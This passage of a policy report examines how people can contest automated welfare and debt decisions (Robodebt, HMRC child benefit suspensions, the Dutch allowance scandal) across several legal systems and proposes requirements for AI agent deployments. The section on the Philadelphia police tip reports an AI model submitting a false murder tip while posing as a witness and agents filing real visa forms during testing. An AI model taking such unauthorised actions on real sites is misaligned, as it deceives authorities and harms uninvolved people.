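In recommendation 18.1, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) proposed that staff not start or continue recovering a debt while someone is disputing it or having it reviewed, unless the law expressly authorises them to. This would have protected the student who objected, but most people with a Robodebt never objected. Under the same recommendation, Services Australia would therefore also give people ample opportunity to challenge a debt before starting to recover it.

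In 2016, Parliament abolished the six-year limit on court action to recover benefit debts. Recommendation 18.2 would restore it. The Commission saw no reason to treat benefit recipients differently from other debtors. A limit would also give the agency a reason to investigate while people still have their payslips.

Collection can continue for too long even when nobody disputes the debt. Carney cites reports from October 2025 that some Australians had overpaid their Centrelink debts by more than A$20,000. He uses them as an example of large-scale harm caused by human or process failures alone.

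### The British child benefit suspensions

In August 2025, Britain's tax authority, HMRC, began using travel records to find parents who had moved abroad but still received child benefit. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how the Home Office compared airline data with HMRC's list of claimants and identified those who appeared to have been away for at least 12 weeks. HMRC immediately stopped their payments and wrote to ask for proof that they lived in the UK. By the end of October, it had stopped payments to 23,794 claimants and asked them for proof.

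HMRC knew the data were unreliable. Airlines record who intends to travel, so a family that cancelled its holiday could appear to have left. The data could also show someone who flew out of Northern Ireland and returned through Dublin as still abroad. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff had therefore checked payroll records first and removed people who were still working in the UK. For the full launch, HMRC had to use temporary staff, decided the check was too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. The Home Office data also covered five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only later. Parents who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area, probably the majority, received a form with 73 questions.

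According to Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, about 14,400 of the 23,700 cases closed by late July 2026 (61 per cent) involved parents who were entitled to the benefit. In Northern Ireland the figure was 744 of 826 (90 per cent). The National Audit Office's press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives a lower total of over 8,000 eligible claimants. That total seems to leave out 5,327 people who also lost their payments but had them restored once HMRC had checked the payroll records.

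The 61 per cent is uncertain. HMRC eventually let parents confirm their eligibility by telephone, without documents, so some of the 14,400 may not have been eligible. But HMRC also ended payments to people who did not reply, and some of them may have been eligible.

HMRC told the auditors that it had not automated these decisions and that staff made each one. If so, human involvement did not prevent most of the suspensions from being wrong. Without the payroll check, staff had little evidence beyond the travel record.

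HMRC had taken the pilot as support for suspending payments immediately, because 61 per cent of the claimants it investigated were ineligible. Whether that was reasonable depends on what a month's notice would have cost. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives about £195 a month. At the pilot's rate, giving notice to 100 such families means paying about £11,900 to the 61 who are not entitled and sparing the other 39 a month without the benefit. Notice is then worthwhile if losing the payment for a month harms an eligible family by more than about £305. In the full launch, the proportions of eligible and ineligible claimants were reversed, which lowers the threshold to about £125.

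Getting £195 a month late may do almost no harm to a family with savings, but the harm to a family without them can far exceed £305. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* quotes a politician, Snowden, who warned that a short suspension could lead to missed rent, debt or reliance on food banks. Carney cites Australia's ombudsman, who said a short suspension under the Targeted Compliance Framework could be "catastrophic" even though the person later got the money back. HMRC could not tell from a flight record which families had savings.

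HMRC could have afforded to give a month's notice. If all 9,300 ineligible claimants had two children, this would have cost about £1.8 million, or 3 per cent of the £60 million that HMRC estimates it saved. HMRC could also have tried to reclaim some of the £1.8 million.

Since March 2026, HMRC has checked payroll records and given parents a month to reply before stopping their payments. Of about 650 new cases closed by late July, slightly more than half involved eligible parents. The travel data are therefore not much better at identifying who has moved abroad, but parents who reply in time now keep receiving payments.

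HMRC backdated the payments it had wrongly stopped and offered compensation to anyone who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, about £63 each. When the auditors asked about claimants' experience, HMRC pointed to the small sum and the low number of complaints. But more than 99 per cent of the eligible claimants received no compensation, and having to prove distress over a few weeks' child benefit would deter most people from asking.

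### The first Robodebt settlement

Australia compensated far more people for Robodebt, but at first it mostly paid them interest. Besides refunding the money it had collected, the government agreed in the class action to pay A$112 million, which Murphy approved in 2021. After A$10.3 million went to legal costs, the agency paid each person simple interest for every day they had been without their money, then divided the remainder in proportion to that interest (Services Australia, *Explaining class action settlement payments*, 2022). At an assumed rate of 4 per cent, someone who got A$1,500 back after two years would receive A$120 plus a share of the remainder. About 44 per cent of recipients got A$100 or less, and only 5 per cent got more than A$1,000.

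The formula gave nothing to about 52,000 people who had received an unlawful demand but never paid it, however much it had frightened them. Murphy thought the claims for distress were weak. He also saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to believe in a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy. That conclusion was defensible on the documents he had, but the government had not produced many of the most damaging ones.

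Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, saw those documents and still did not propose a compensation scheme. SBS's *The Robodebt inquiry made this 'reluctant' call on victims' compensation* quotes her reason, that it was "impossible to devise any set of criteria" that would apply to everyone. She thought the government could better use the money to raise benefits. Kristin O'Connell of the Antipoverty Centre, a campaign group, welcomed higher benefits but objected that many victims no longer received any. She also argued that a government that has caused harm on this scale must take on the complex task of repairing it. O'Connell is right about who would miss out, since a former student who now has a job gains nothing from a higher student allowance.

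Holmes's inquiry led to compensation anyway. In 2024 two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, used the newly public documents to try to overturn the first settlement. They wanted to claim misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully and would probably cause harm, or recklessly ignored the risk of both. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, more than four times the original amount. Attorney-General Rowland, in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, attributed the size of the payment to the harm the scheme had done. But people had suffered most of that harm before 2021, and the main change since then was in the evidence against the government.

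### Flat payments and individual assessment

The new settlement, which Beach approved in June 2026, lets most people choose between a fixed sum and an assessment of their own losses. The other large schemes handle compensation differently.

| Scheme | Flat payment | Individual assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, 2021 | None | Only a calculation of interest |
| Robodebt, 2026 | A$1,750, or A$1,000 for people with less obvious losses | Yes, with caps on some types of harm |
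| Income apportionment | Up to A$600 | No |
| Dutch childcare allowance | €30,000 | Yes, for larger losses |
| Horizon | £600,000 after an overturned conviction, £75,000 in many other cases | Yes, for larger losses |

People who repaid an unlawful Robodebt can get the A$1,750 without proving anything, because the department's records show they paid. Those who never paid one, or who turned out to owe at least as much as the department took, must show that the demand harmed them to get A$1,000. In an individual assessment, a person can receive up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury and up to A$20,000 for other distress, but only if that distress followed from a financial loss or physical harm. Aggravated damages have no cap. Again, people whose debts the department had calculated from their own payslips and bank statements receive nothing.

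Larger payments, which are individually assessed, take longer than fixed ones. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected dates for fixed payments and mid-2028 for the first individually assessed ones, nearly nine years after the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone. One objector told the court that the scheme required people to prove harm from a period when they were least able to seek help. Beach expected the administrators to be sensible about missing documents.

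Individual assessment also costs more. The government will pay up to A$60 million to run the scheme, or about A$480 for each of the roughly 125,000 people who have registered, according to SBS. The company that financed the case gets A$35 million out of the compensation itself, about half of what it asked for. British subpostmasters lost a much larger share of their £57.75 million settlement in 2019. Legal and funding costs left about £12 million for 555 people, and the government later set up further compensation schemes.

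Only about 34 per cent of eligible people had registered for the new Robodebt settlement, whereas the first settlement had not required registration. Beach thought this rate was neither impressive nor troubling, partly because many of these people struggle with any kind of bureaucracy. However, failure to register seems a poor reason to deny someone the fixed A$1,750 when the department already has their repayments on file. The government gets back whatever remains of the A$475 million, so it has no financial reason to look for people who did not register.

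The apportionment scheme shows how a flat payment can work when almost nobody can reconstruct their losses. Even someone who could prove an old underpayment would usually have gained nothing by appealing, because a change to a benefit rate is not backdated if the person waits more than 13 weeks to query the rate. The government set aside A$286 million for the whole solution. That would cover the maximum payment for fewer than 480,000 people, although up to three million may have had affected debts.

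The same law retrospectively made the old calculations valid, so people got a payment but lost their legal argument. Cancelling all the debts would have been simpler, but the government said this would be unfair to other debtors. The ombudsman considered that a very weak reason, given that the government had caused the overpayments. The government did raise the limit for waiving small debts to A$250.

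The Dutch payments were much larger, so it mattered more who qualified. In 2020 the cabinet expected a few thousand victims. By September 2021 more than 47,000 parents had come forward, and according to NL Times' *Council of State concerned compensation scheme for child benefits scandal victims will fail* (2021), only 546 had said they were satisfied with €30,000. The Council of State warned that the process had become too complex and that the intended speed was becoming unachievable. The number of applicants later passed 68,000, and 44,000 of them received compensation. At €30,000 each, those payments total at least €1.3 billion, before any larger individual claims.

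In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 were not victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises NRC's evidence, which came from seven people closely involved and from internal emails and memos. These parents qualified because the tax authority had supposedly stopped their allowance without sending a letter first. Officials warned from the start that records of many such letters existed, but the responsible politicians blocked the use of those records. The government's audit service has since confirmed that the records are accurate. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the report, but said nobody could know how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file.

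The ministry chose to believe the parents because it assumed the records were incomplete. That was a fair rule for missing evidence, especially after years in which the tax authority had believed its own files over parents' receipts. It was no longer fair once officials had pointed to records that nobody would open. If NRC's number is right, the mistake cost at least €600 million. Checking all 44,000 files at €1,000 each would have cost €44 million, about as much as 1,500 wrong payments. But a letter does not prove that the tax authority treated a parent fairly, since the authority could still have reclaimed a whole year's allowance over a small shortfall. Some of the 20,000 may have had a valid claim on other grounds.

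Flat payments are therefore safest when they are small or when a reliable record shows who qualifies. An overturned conviction is such a record, which makes the £600,000 offer to former subpostmasters easier to administer than the Dutch €30,000. When the payment would be large and no such record exists, the payer can send a modest sum to everyone who might qualify and examine larger claims individually. The city that wrongly refused 300 tenants might pay each of them the missing rent support and €200. A tenant who lost her home could then ask for an individual assessment without delaying payments to the other 299.

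### What money did not restore

When Beach approved the new settlement, he called the suffering immeasurable and said that no amount of money could ever be adequate. Two mothers who had lost their sons had spoken at the hearing. The settlement now covers people who were close to someone whose death a Robodebt helped to cause, but only if they developed a recognised psychiatric illness as a result.

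The Dutch national statistics office reported in 2021 that the authorities had taken more than 1,100 children of affected parents into care. The figure does not show how many of those children would have stayed at home if the tax authority had not pursued their parents. A family trying to prove the connection would have to reconstruct, years later, how the debt had affected it.

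## Which actions of an AI agent people can contest under current law

People can appeal or claim redress only if the law recognises something to appeal against, usually a decision. This was simple with Robodebt because every debt notice was a decision. An AI agent that handles a tenant's claim for rent support might match her to a payroll record, calculate her income, reject a letter from her former employer, move her claim to a slower queue and then refuse it. Any of these steps could be wrong, but she may have a right to appeal only against the refusal.

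In *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond* (1990), the High Court of Australia held that people can generally challenge only final or operative decisions under the main federal law on judicial review. A conclusion that an official reaches along the way counts as a decision only if a statute provides for that conclusion. This rule is sensible for human officials, since a dispute could otherwise go to court several times before the official made a final decision.

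*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) is harder to defend. A taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive the interest on his tax debt if he paid a lump sum by a certain date, and he paid. The tax office then told him that no official had considered waiving all the interest. Two of the three judges on the Full Federal Court agreed that there had been no decision, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one. On that reasoning, an agent could send a letter that people act on even though nobody has made a decision. Australian social security law avoids this problem by treating a computer program's decision as the decision of the department's secretary.

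### Demerits and suspensions in Australia

That rule helps only if the program's output counts as a decision. Many important steps under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which governs payments to unemployed Australians, do not count as decisions. Private employment firms, known as providers, set most job seekers' tasks, such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. If someone misses a task without a valid reason, the provider can record a demerit.

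After three demerits, the provider interviews the job seeker to check that the tasks suit her circumstances. After five in six months, Services Australia does its own capability assessment. If it finds that she can do what her plan requires, she enters the "Penalty Zone". Her next failure there suspends her payment immediately, and Services Australia investigates whether she had a reasonable excuse. If she didn't, she loses one week's payment. The second penalty is two weeks' payment. At the third, Services Australia cancels her payment, and she has to wait four weeks before applying again.

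The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) sets out which of these steps people can have reviewed.

| Step | Who takes it | Can the job seeker have it reviewed? |
|---|---|---|
| Demerit | Provider | No, she can only complain to the provider or the employment department |
| Capability assessment | Services Australia | No |
| Suspension | Provider, or the system automatically in the Penalty Zone | Yes, by Services Australia and then the tribunal |
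| Reduction or cancellation | Services Australia | Yes, by Services Australia and then the tribunal |

A job seeker can therefore challenge a suspension, but has no right to a review of the five demerits that exposed her to it. The capability assessment doesn't provide that review, because it covers whether her tasks are suitable, not whether she deserved each demerit.

Some demerits were certainly wrong. Between July 2022 and July 2024, the employment department's own checks removed 17 per cent of the recorded failures that had put someone in the Penalty Zone. If 17 per cent of all demerits were wrong, independently of one another, and nobody removed any, 61 per cent of people with five demerits would have at least one they did not deserve. Without it, they would not yet have reached five. The real figure could be higher or lower, because a provider that misunderstands someone's illness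 may make the same mistake five times.

The framework also provides unusually direct evidence of what talking to the affected person can reveal. Services Australia carried out 3,820 capability assessments of providers' clients between July and September 2024 and found that 51 per cent could not meet their requirements. In about 60 per cent of those cases, the main reason was something the person had not disclosed before, or at least something the provider had not recorded. Services Australia also investigated 18,170 alleged failures in the Penalty Zone between April 2022 and July 2024. It rejected 27 per cent of them after talking to the job seekers, who had already lost access to their payments. Common reasons for rejection were illness and confusion about what the person had to do.

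Neither percentage is an error rate for the whole framework, since both come from people who had reached its later stages. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman noticed that the outcome of an assessment depended heavily on how well people could speak up for themselves to an officer they had never met, so some of those who failed to give a good excuse may have had one.

### Safeguards at the last step

Most of the harm happened before people reached the steps with the strongest protection. In 2023–24, providers issued 1,373,295 payment suspensions to 734,220 people, of whom only 6,895 (fewer than 1 per cent) went on to receive a financial penalty. A suspension may cause someone to miss rent even if the payment later resumes in full.

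The protection failed even at the last step, because nobody had updated the system when Parliament made certain penalties discretionary in April 2022. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the system kept cancelling payments automatically, and 964 people unlawfully lost their payments before the department paused these cancellations in July 2024. Another 45 lost theirs under a different section of the law after that pause. The law that introduced the discretion also required the department's secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework, but the secretary had still not done so more than three years later.

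These people had a right to appeal, but the cancellation letter said that the person had no reasonable excuse without explaining why, and it mentioned review in small print at the end. In one of the four recorded investigations that the ombudsman's staff examined, the officer did not offer a review. The department could not say how many provider decisions job seekers had challenged, so it could not calculate a catch rate.

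In December 2025 the government announced A$44 million to fix the framework. Most of it will pay for "human decision-makers" to consider people's circumstances before a payment is reduced or cancelled, according to The Point (2026). The employment department's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (DEWR, 2025) also describes safeguards for decisions that may reduce or cancel a payment. On that description, the new officials would protect the 6,895 people but not the roughly 727,000 others whose payments were only suspended.

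The ombudsman had proposed giving people in the Penalty Zone five days to respond before a suspension, as everyone else already gets. Services Australia did not accept this, saying that the decision belonged to the employment department (DEWR). DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025) accepted the recommendations "as they pertain to the department", but agreeing to review the process does not commit the department to the five days. In response to Deloitte's review of the framework, ACOSS (2025), the national welfare body, demanded a stop to all suspensions and penalties.

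### What should count as a contestable action

The demerits suggest a definition based on what an action does to somebody and not on whether a statute calls it a decision. A contestable agent action is anything an AI agent does, or fails to do, that

- takes something from a person;
- refuses or delays something she has asked for; or
- creates information that somebody may later use against her.

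Suspending a payment or recording a demerit meets this definition, but opening a file or drafting a letter that the agent never sends does not. The person does not need to have used the system or even know that it exists.

This definition is too broad to allow a separate appeal against everything it covers. If a city's agent refuses 20,000 claims a year and each involves ten steps that might count against the tenant, tenants could bring 200,000 appeals a year. The city can usually wait until the agent refuses a claim and then let the reviewer examine every step behind the refusal, which keeps the benefit of the rule in *Bond*. Similarly, a job seeker would not need a separate hearing about each demerit if the tribunal could strike out a wrong one when reviewing her suspension. She would still need to know about each demerit when she received it, because a bus delay is much harder to prove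 five months later.

Waiting for the final decision doesn't work when an earlier step, like a suspension, causes immediate harm, or when no final decision ever comes.

### Advice that an official follows

Suppose the city's agent only makes a recommendation on the tenant's claim, "income €2,150, over the limit, recommend refusal", and an official approves it. The city can then say that a person made the decision. But if the official reads 200 files a day, she has a little over two minutes for each. She also sees the same outdated payroll record as the agent.

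The tenant can appeal against the refusal in the ordinary way, since a public agency has clearly made a decision. But because an official spent two minutes on it, she may lose any additional right that applies only to automated decisions, such as an explanation of how the software calculated her income. This could leave her with less protection than if the agent had acted alone. If the decision came from a company with no duty to offer appeals, those additional rights might be the only ones she had.

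### An application that nobody refuses

An agent might instead wrongly close the tenant's claim as a duplicate without telling her, or wait indefinitely for a document it never requested. She would get no money but would have no refusal to appeal.

General administrative law partly covers this. Dutch law treats an agency's failure to decide on time as a decision, so the applicant can appeal. In the United States, federal courts can order a federal agency to take an action it has unreasonably delayed, and Australia's judicial review statute has a similar provision. These rules were written for slow officials but should work equally well for a stalled agent. But they only help if the tenant realises her claim is stuck, and an automatic message thanking her for her patience could delay that for months. They also apply only to public bodies. A shop that never answers a refund request may be breaking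 its contract, but few customers will go to court over €80.

### The false police tip

An agent can also harm somebody who has never dealt with its deployer. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the page's form and indicated that it might have information about a killing. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes the model as posing as someone with knowledge of the case.

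The police did not know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites among four kinds of unintended behaviour, and describes the impact of the cases found so far as minimal. That seems fair, but in Philadelphia a spam label that Anthropic did not control kept the tip from investigators.

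Suppose the tip had named a man who once lived near the victim, and detectives had questioned him. He would be an affected person under the definition above, because the agent created information that somebody used against him. But he would have almost nothing to contest, because Anthropic made no decision about him and a detective, not a computer, chose to question him. He might never see the tip, and if he did, he would probably assume a person had sent it.

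A right to correct false personal data would suit him better than a right to contest decisions, because it applies even if no one has made a decision. European data protection law gives people this right, although police can restrict access to their files during an investigation. To use it, he would still have to know that the record existed. Only the deployer, which has the agent's logs, could reliably discover the error and tell the police. After 81 days, the detectives might already have searched his home.

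The same gap could affect people dealing with the government on other matters. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August 2026, after practice versions of the site failed to load. An incomplete form in a real applicant's name might have held up her genuine application. The White House responded by telling AI companies to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately. Immediate disclosure would shorten a delay like the one in Philadelphia, but companies would report to the government, and Cross describes no requirement to tell the person named in a form.

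### The European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is the best-known right against automated decisions. It covers decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing of personal data and that have legal effects on someone or affect her in a similarly significant way. It forbids these decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises them. When a deployer relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union has said that a national law authorising such decisions must provide these rights too.

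The word "solely" appears to exclude every case in which an official approves what the software recommends. The court narrowed this exclusion in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman would have had no effective protection, because SCHUFA could have denied making a decision and the bank could not have explained the score.

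This reasoning should help the tenant whose refusal an official approved. If officials almost always follow the agent's recommendation, the recommendation looks much like SCHUFA's score. But the court did not say how often a recommendation must be followed for this reasoning to apply. SCHUFA was also a separate company, and a city might argue that its own official's approval is different. The tenant would need to know how many recommendations officials reject, and only the city has that figure.

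In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court decided what a person can learn about such a decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to assess her data. Giving her a formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. Like other counterfactual explanations, this may leave out the item of data that is wrong. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see.

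Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that are not solely automated. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Those systems include ones that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or determine eligibility for public benefits, so the rent support agent would be covered even if an official approved every refusal. The tenant could demand a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, but she would need to find a right to a review in another law.

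It is also uncertain whether she can use Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the EU passed Regulation 2026/1744, which moved the main deadline for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Article 86 may formally have started on time, because it is in a different chapter of the Act from the duties on high-risk systems. But it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and a deployer can argue that nobody has to apply that classification until the later date. Until a court rules on this, people can safely rely on Article 86 only from December 2027.

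According to Mills, a duty to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system did start in August 2026. The tenant will know if she is talking to a chatbot, but not necessarily that an agent calculated her income. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the 2026 amendments from the opposite direction. He argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has postponed this problem without fixing it.

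### The United Kingdom

Britain kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced most of it with new rules that took effect in February 2026. Deployers can now generally make significant decisions by software alone, unless they use especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. They must tell the person affected about the decision and let that person respond, obtain human intervention, and contest the result.

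These safeguards apply only to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". The Act requires deployers to consider how far profiling determined the result, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, has long advised that reviewers need the authority and competence to overrule the software. It warns that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they really assessed the case.

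This test determines whether the parents whose child benefit was wrongly suspended in 2025 had any special protection. If HMRC's staff were meaningfully involved, neither the old rule nor the new one would have given them any. Otherwise, HMRC would have had to meet the rules on automated decisions. A parent whose payment was suspended could hardly have known whether staff were meaningfully involved.

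### The United States

Americans have no general federal right against automated decisions. Due process binds public bodies whether a person or a computer decides, and the notice it requires must be understandable, as Lawfare points out. A workshop that Lawfare describes also made the sound but nonbinding recommendation that software should never displace the criteria in the law. For example, if the law promises medically necessary care, a patient should be able to rely on needs that the software did not consider.

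Federal agencies also have to follow instructions from the White House budget office. A 2024 memorandum, which Abiri cites, required them to notify people and provide human consideration and remedies when AI contributed to an adverse decision. Memorandum M-25-21 replaced it in April 2025. The new rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must offer timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal. M-25-21 dropped the general duty to notify people of adverse decisions, so someone may have a right to a review without knowing that AI was involved. Agencies can also waive the requirements, and the memorandum does not itself give anyone a right to sue.

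State laws vary widely. California's privacy regulator has adopted rules for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs or healthcare. From January 2027, these businesses must tell people in advance and generally let them opt out. A business can refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. They do not apply to a decision if a human reviewer understands the output, considers other relevant information and can change the result. They also exclude government agencies, so rules like these would not have helped anyone whom Michigan accused of fraud through its unemployment system.

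### Canada and Australia

Of these rules, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers the widest range of automated involvement in a decision. It applies to technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of a federal official making an administrative decision, so it covers an agent that only recommends a refusal. Before using a system, a department must assess its likely impact on a scale of four levels. A person must make the final decision at the upper two levels. The department must also give notice, explain the decision and tell people how they can challenge it. But the directive does not create an appeal where none exists, and it does not bind provinces or private companies.

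Australia still lacks the general framework for automated decisions that the Royal Commission recommended. From 10 December 2026, government agencies and most larger companies must describe their use of automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty covers programs that make a decision or do something "substantially and directly related" to making it, if the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. This could include software that records demerits. But a job seeker would get only a general description on a website, with no notice about her own case and no additional right of review. Australians who want a benefit decision changed still depend on social security law and the tribunal that Parliament reformed in 2024.

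### How the rules compare

| Rule | Does it cover advice that an official follows? | How serious must the effect be? | Does it provide human review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if the decision draws strongly on it | Legal or similarly significant | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for listed high-risk systems | Legal or similarly significant, and harmful in the person's view | No, only an explanation |
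| UK data law | Only if human involvement is not meaningful | Legal or similarly significant | Yes |
| US federal memorandum | Yes, if it is a principal basis | Legal, material, binding or significant | Yes, with an appeal when appropriate |
| California's rules | Only if human involvement falls short | Listed subjects, such as jobs and housing | Yes, if the business uses it to avoid an opt-out |
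| Canada's directive | Yes | Any effect on legal rights, privileges or interests | A person decides at the upper two levels, and other review depends on existing law |
| Australia's privacy rule | Yes, if closely related to the decision | Significant effect on rights or interests | No |

If people can contest only solely automated decisions, deployers have a reason to add a person at the end, whether or not that person can correct anything. A better test for the tenant is whether she would still have been refused if the agent had calculated her income correctly. The Canadian and American federal rules come closer to this test.

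A threshold of significance is more reasonable, because a shop cannot offer an elaborate review of every €80 refund. But deployers usually apply the threshold to one action at a time. A single demerit or a move to a slower claims queue looks trivial, though five demerits can put someone at risk of losing her income. It is more sensible to judge an action by what it could lead to, together with the others that count towards the same result.

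None of these rules would help the man in the invented version of the Philadelphia case much. They protect people when someone makes a decision about them, but the agent only sent information to the police. His best hope would be ordinary law on false statements or personal data.

None of these rules expressly requires a deployer that loses one case to reopen similar ones. The American memorandum and the Canadian directive require agencies to monitor their systems. Monitoring may reveal a fault, but it does not compensate anyone. The GDPR requires deployers to take every reasonable step to correct inaccurate personal data without delay. Suppose one tenant proves that the city's payroll file lists a job she has left, and 399 other refusals rest on the same kind of outdated record. The city arguably has to correct all 400 records, but the GDPR does not clearly require it to decide the other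 399 claims again.

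## What a deployment of AI agents should require

Under most current law, a city that loses one tenant's appeal can leave 399 similar refusals in place. The ten requirements below would close that gap and others that the inquiries exposed. They apply to any deployer, public or private, whose AI agent makes or prepares adverse decisions. Each includes a test that an outsider, such as an auditor or an advice centre, can carry out, because a deployer's assurances may be wrong. Officials assured the ombudsman that Robodebt was lawful when it was not. Some tests require the deployer's files, and a deployer that refuses to open them fails those tests.

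| Requirement | Failure it answers | Who must meet it | Outside test | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that reaches the person and names the decision | Michigan sent fraud notices to old addresses | Deployer | Phone 20 recipients and ask what the decision was and how to object | Inquiry findings |
| Fixed record of inputs, actions, model version and rule | A rerun may not show why an agent rejected a letter | Deployer and supplier | Pick an old decision at random and ask for its full record | Published proposals |
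| Proof on the deployer | Robodebt made people disprove an average | Deployer | Check that the evidence for 20 debts is older than the bills | Inquiry findings for public debts, inference for companies |
| Human reviewer with power to reverse | Michigan's staff followed the computer's logic trees | Deployer, then an outside body | Submit cases with known errors and count the reversals | Inquiry findings and published proposals |
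| No irreversible enforcement during a dispute | Robodebt took tax refunds | Deployer and its debt collectors | Compare the dates of objections and collections | Inquiry findings |
| Route for people who never used the system | Police learned of a false tip after 81 days | Deployer | Object without an account or case number and time the reply | Published proposals |
| Publication of rulings and overturn data | Hardly anyone knew of 431 adverse rulings | Deployer and tribunal | Look up last quarter's lost, settled and withdrawn cases | Inquiry findings |
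| Search for similar cases | The department applied each ruling to one person | Deployer | Pick a lost appeal and ask what happened to others with the same fault | Inference |
| Error level at which the agent stops | Robodebt continued for years after the first adverse rulings | Deployer, with a regulator's approval of the level | Compare the latest random sample with the limit | Published proposals for a way out, inference for the number |
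| Money for redress | The second Robodebt settlement won approval six years after the scheme ended | Deployer | Compare the reserve with the estimated number of wrong decisions | Inference |

The rows based on inquiry findings have the best support, although the inquiries showed only that a safeguard was missing and not how well it would have worked. The inferences have weaker support. Australia and Michigan eventually reopened similar cases, but only under pressure from courts and the press, and neither had a duty to look for such cases after the first lost appeal.

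Published descriptions of AI agents seldom explain how to undo or challenge an agent's actions. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Forty clearly showed which tools the agent used, and 37 clearly showed how the system recorded its actions. Only two clearly explained how to undo an action, and only one explained how to challenge it, in a general design for contestable AI rather than a description of a working agent. The sample was not random, and one person did most of the coding. Many of the papers also had other purposes, so deployers may have safeguards they have not described, but people affected by an agent's decisions cannot use safeguards they don't know about.

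### Details that decide whether the requirements work

Notice and the route for outsiders work only if a person can identify the action she objects to. Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each action an identifier that affected people outside the system can also use. The tenant's refusal would carry a number that a reviewer could use to find the payroll record and the rejected letter. A form that an agent sends to the police would carry a similar number, the deployer's name and a contact address. The software that passes an agent's actions to the outside world should add these details automatically. The agent can't be trusted to add them, since the one in Philadelphia posed as a person with knowledge of a murder.

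People also need help to appeal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme suggested a national phone line for advocates and more face-to-face support. It also wanted Services Australia to stop markers of vulnerability from expiring automatically and to speak to the person concerned before removing one.

The record should last as long as the decision can harm the person. Stewart's three years would be too short for a debt that an agency can pursue for six years. But complete logs contain a lot of private information, so access should depend on the reader's role. The tenant should see everything about her own claim, while an auditor may need the agent's instructions and a sample of other files.

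*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) goes further and would require a system to give the same output whenever it gets the same input. Many agents built on language models would fail this requirement. A city could meet it by letting the agent collect and read documents while an ordinary program adds up the income and applies the limit. An official would confirm any figure that the agent read differently on a second attempt. Reproducible answers can still be wrong, as with Robodebt's formula, which gave the same wrong answer every time.

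An AI model may do the first review, but it can make the same mistakes as the agent. The tenant must therefore be able to reach a person who can reverse the refusal without a manager's approval. Companies also need an outside stage of appeal. Abiri suggests a separate internal appeals unit, with an ombudsman, tribunal or regulator above it.

Publication should cover more than lost cases. The Commonwealth Ombudsman suggests that an agency could pay for the other side's lawyer in a test case, so that a tribunal hears both sides argued properly. A test case would have settled cheaply whether averaging was lawful, and the department could not have kept quietly accepting defeats.

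### Severity and reversibility

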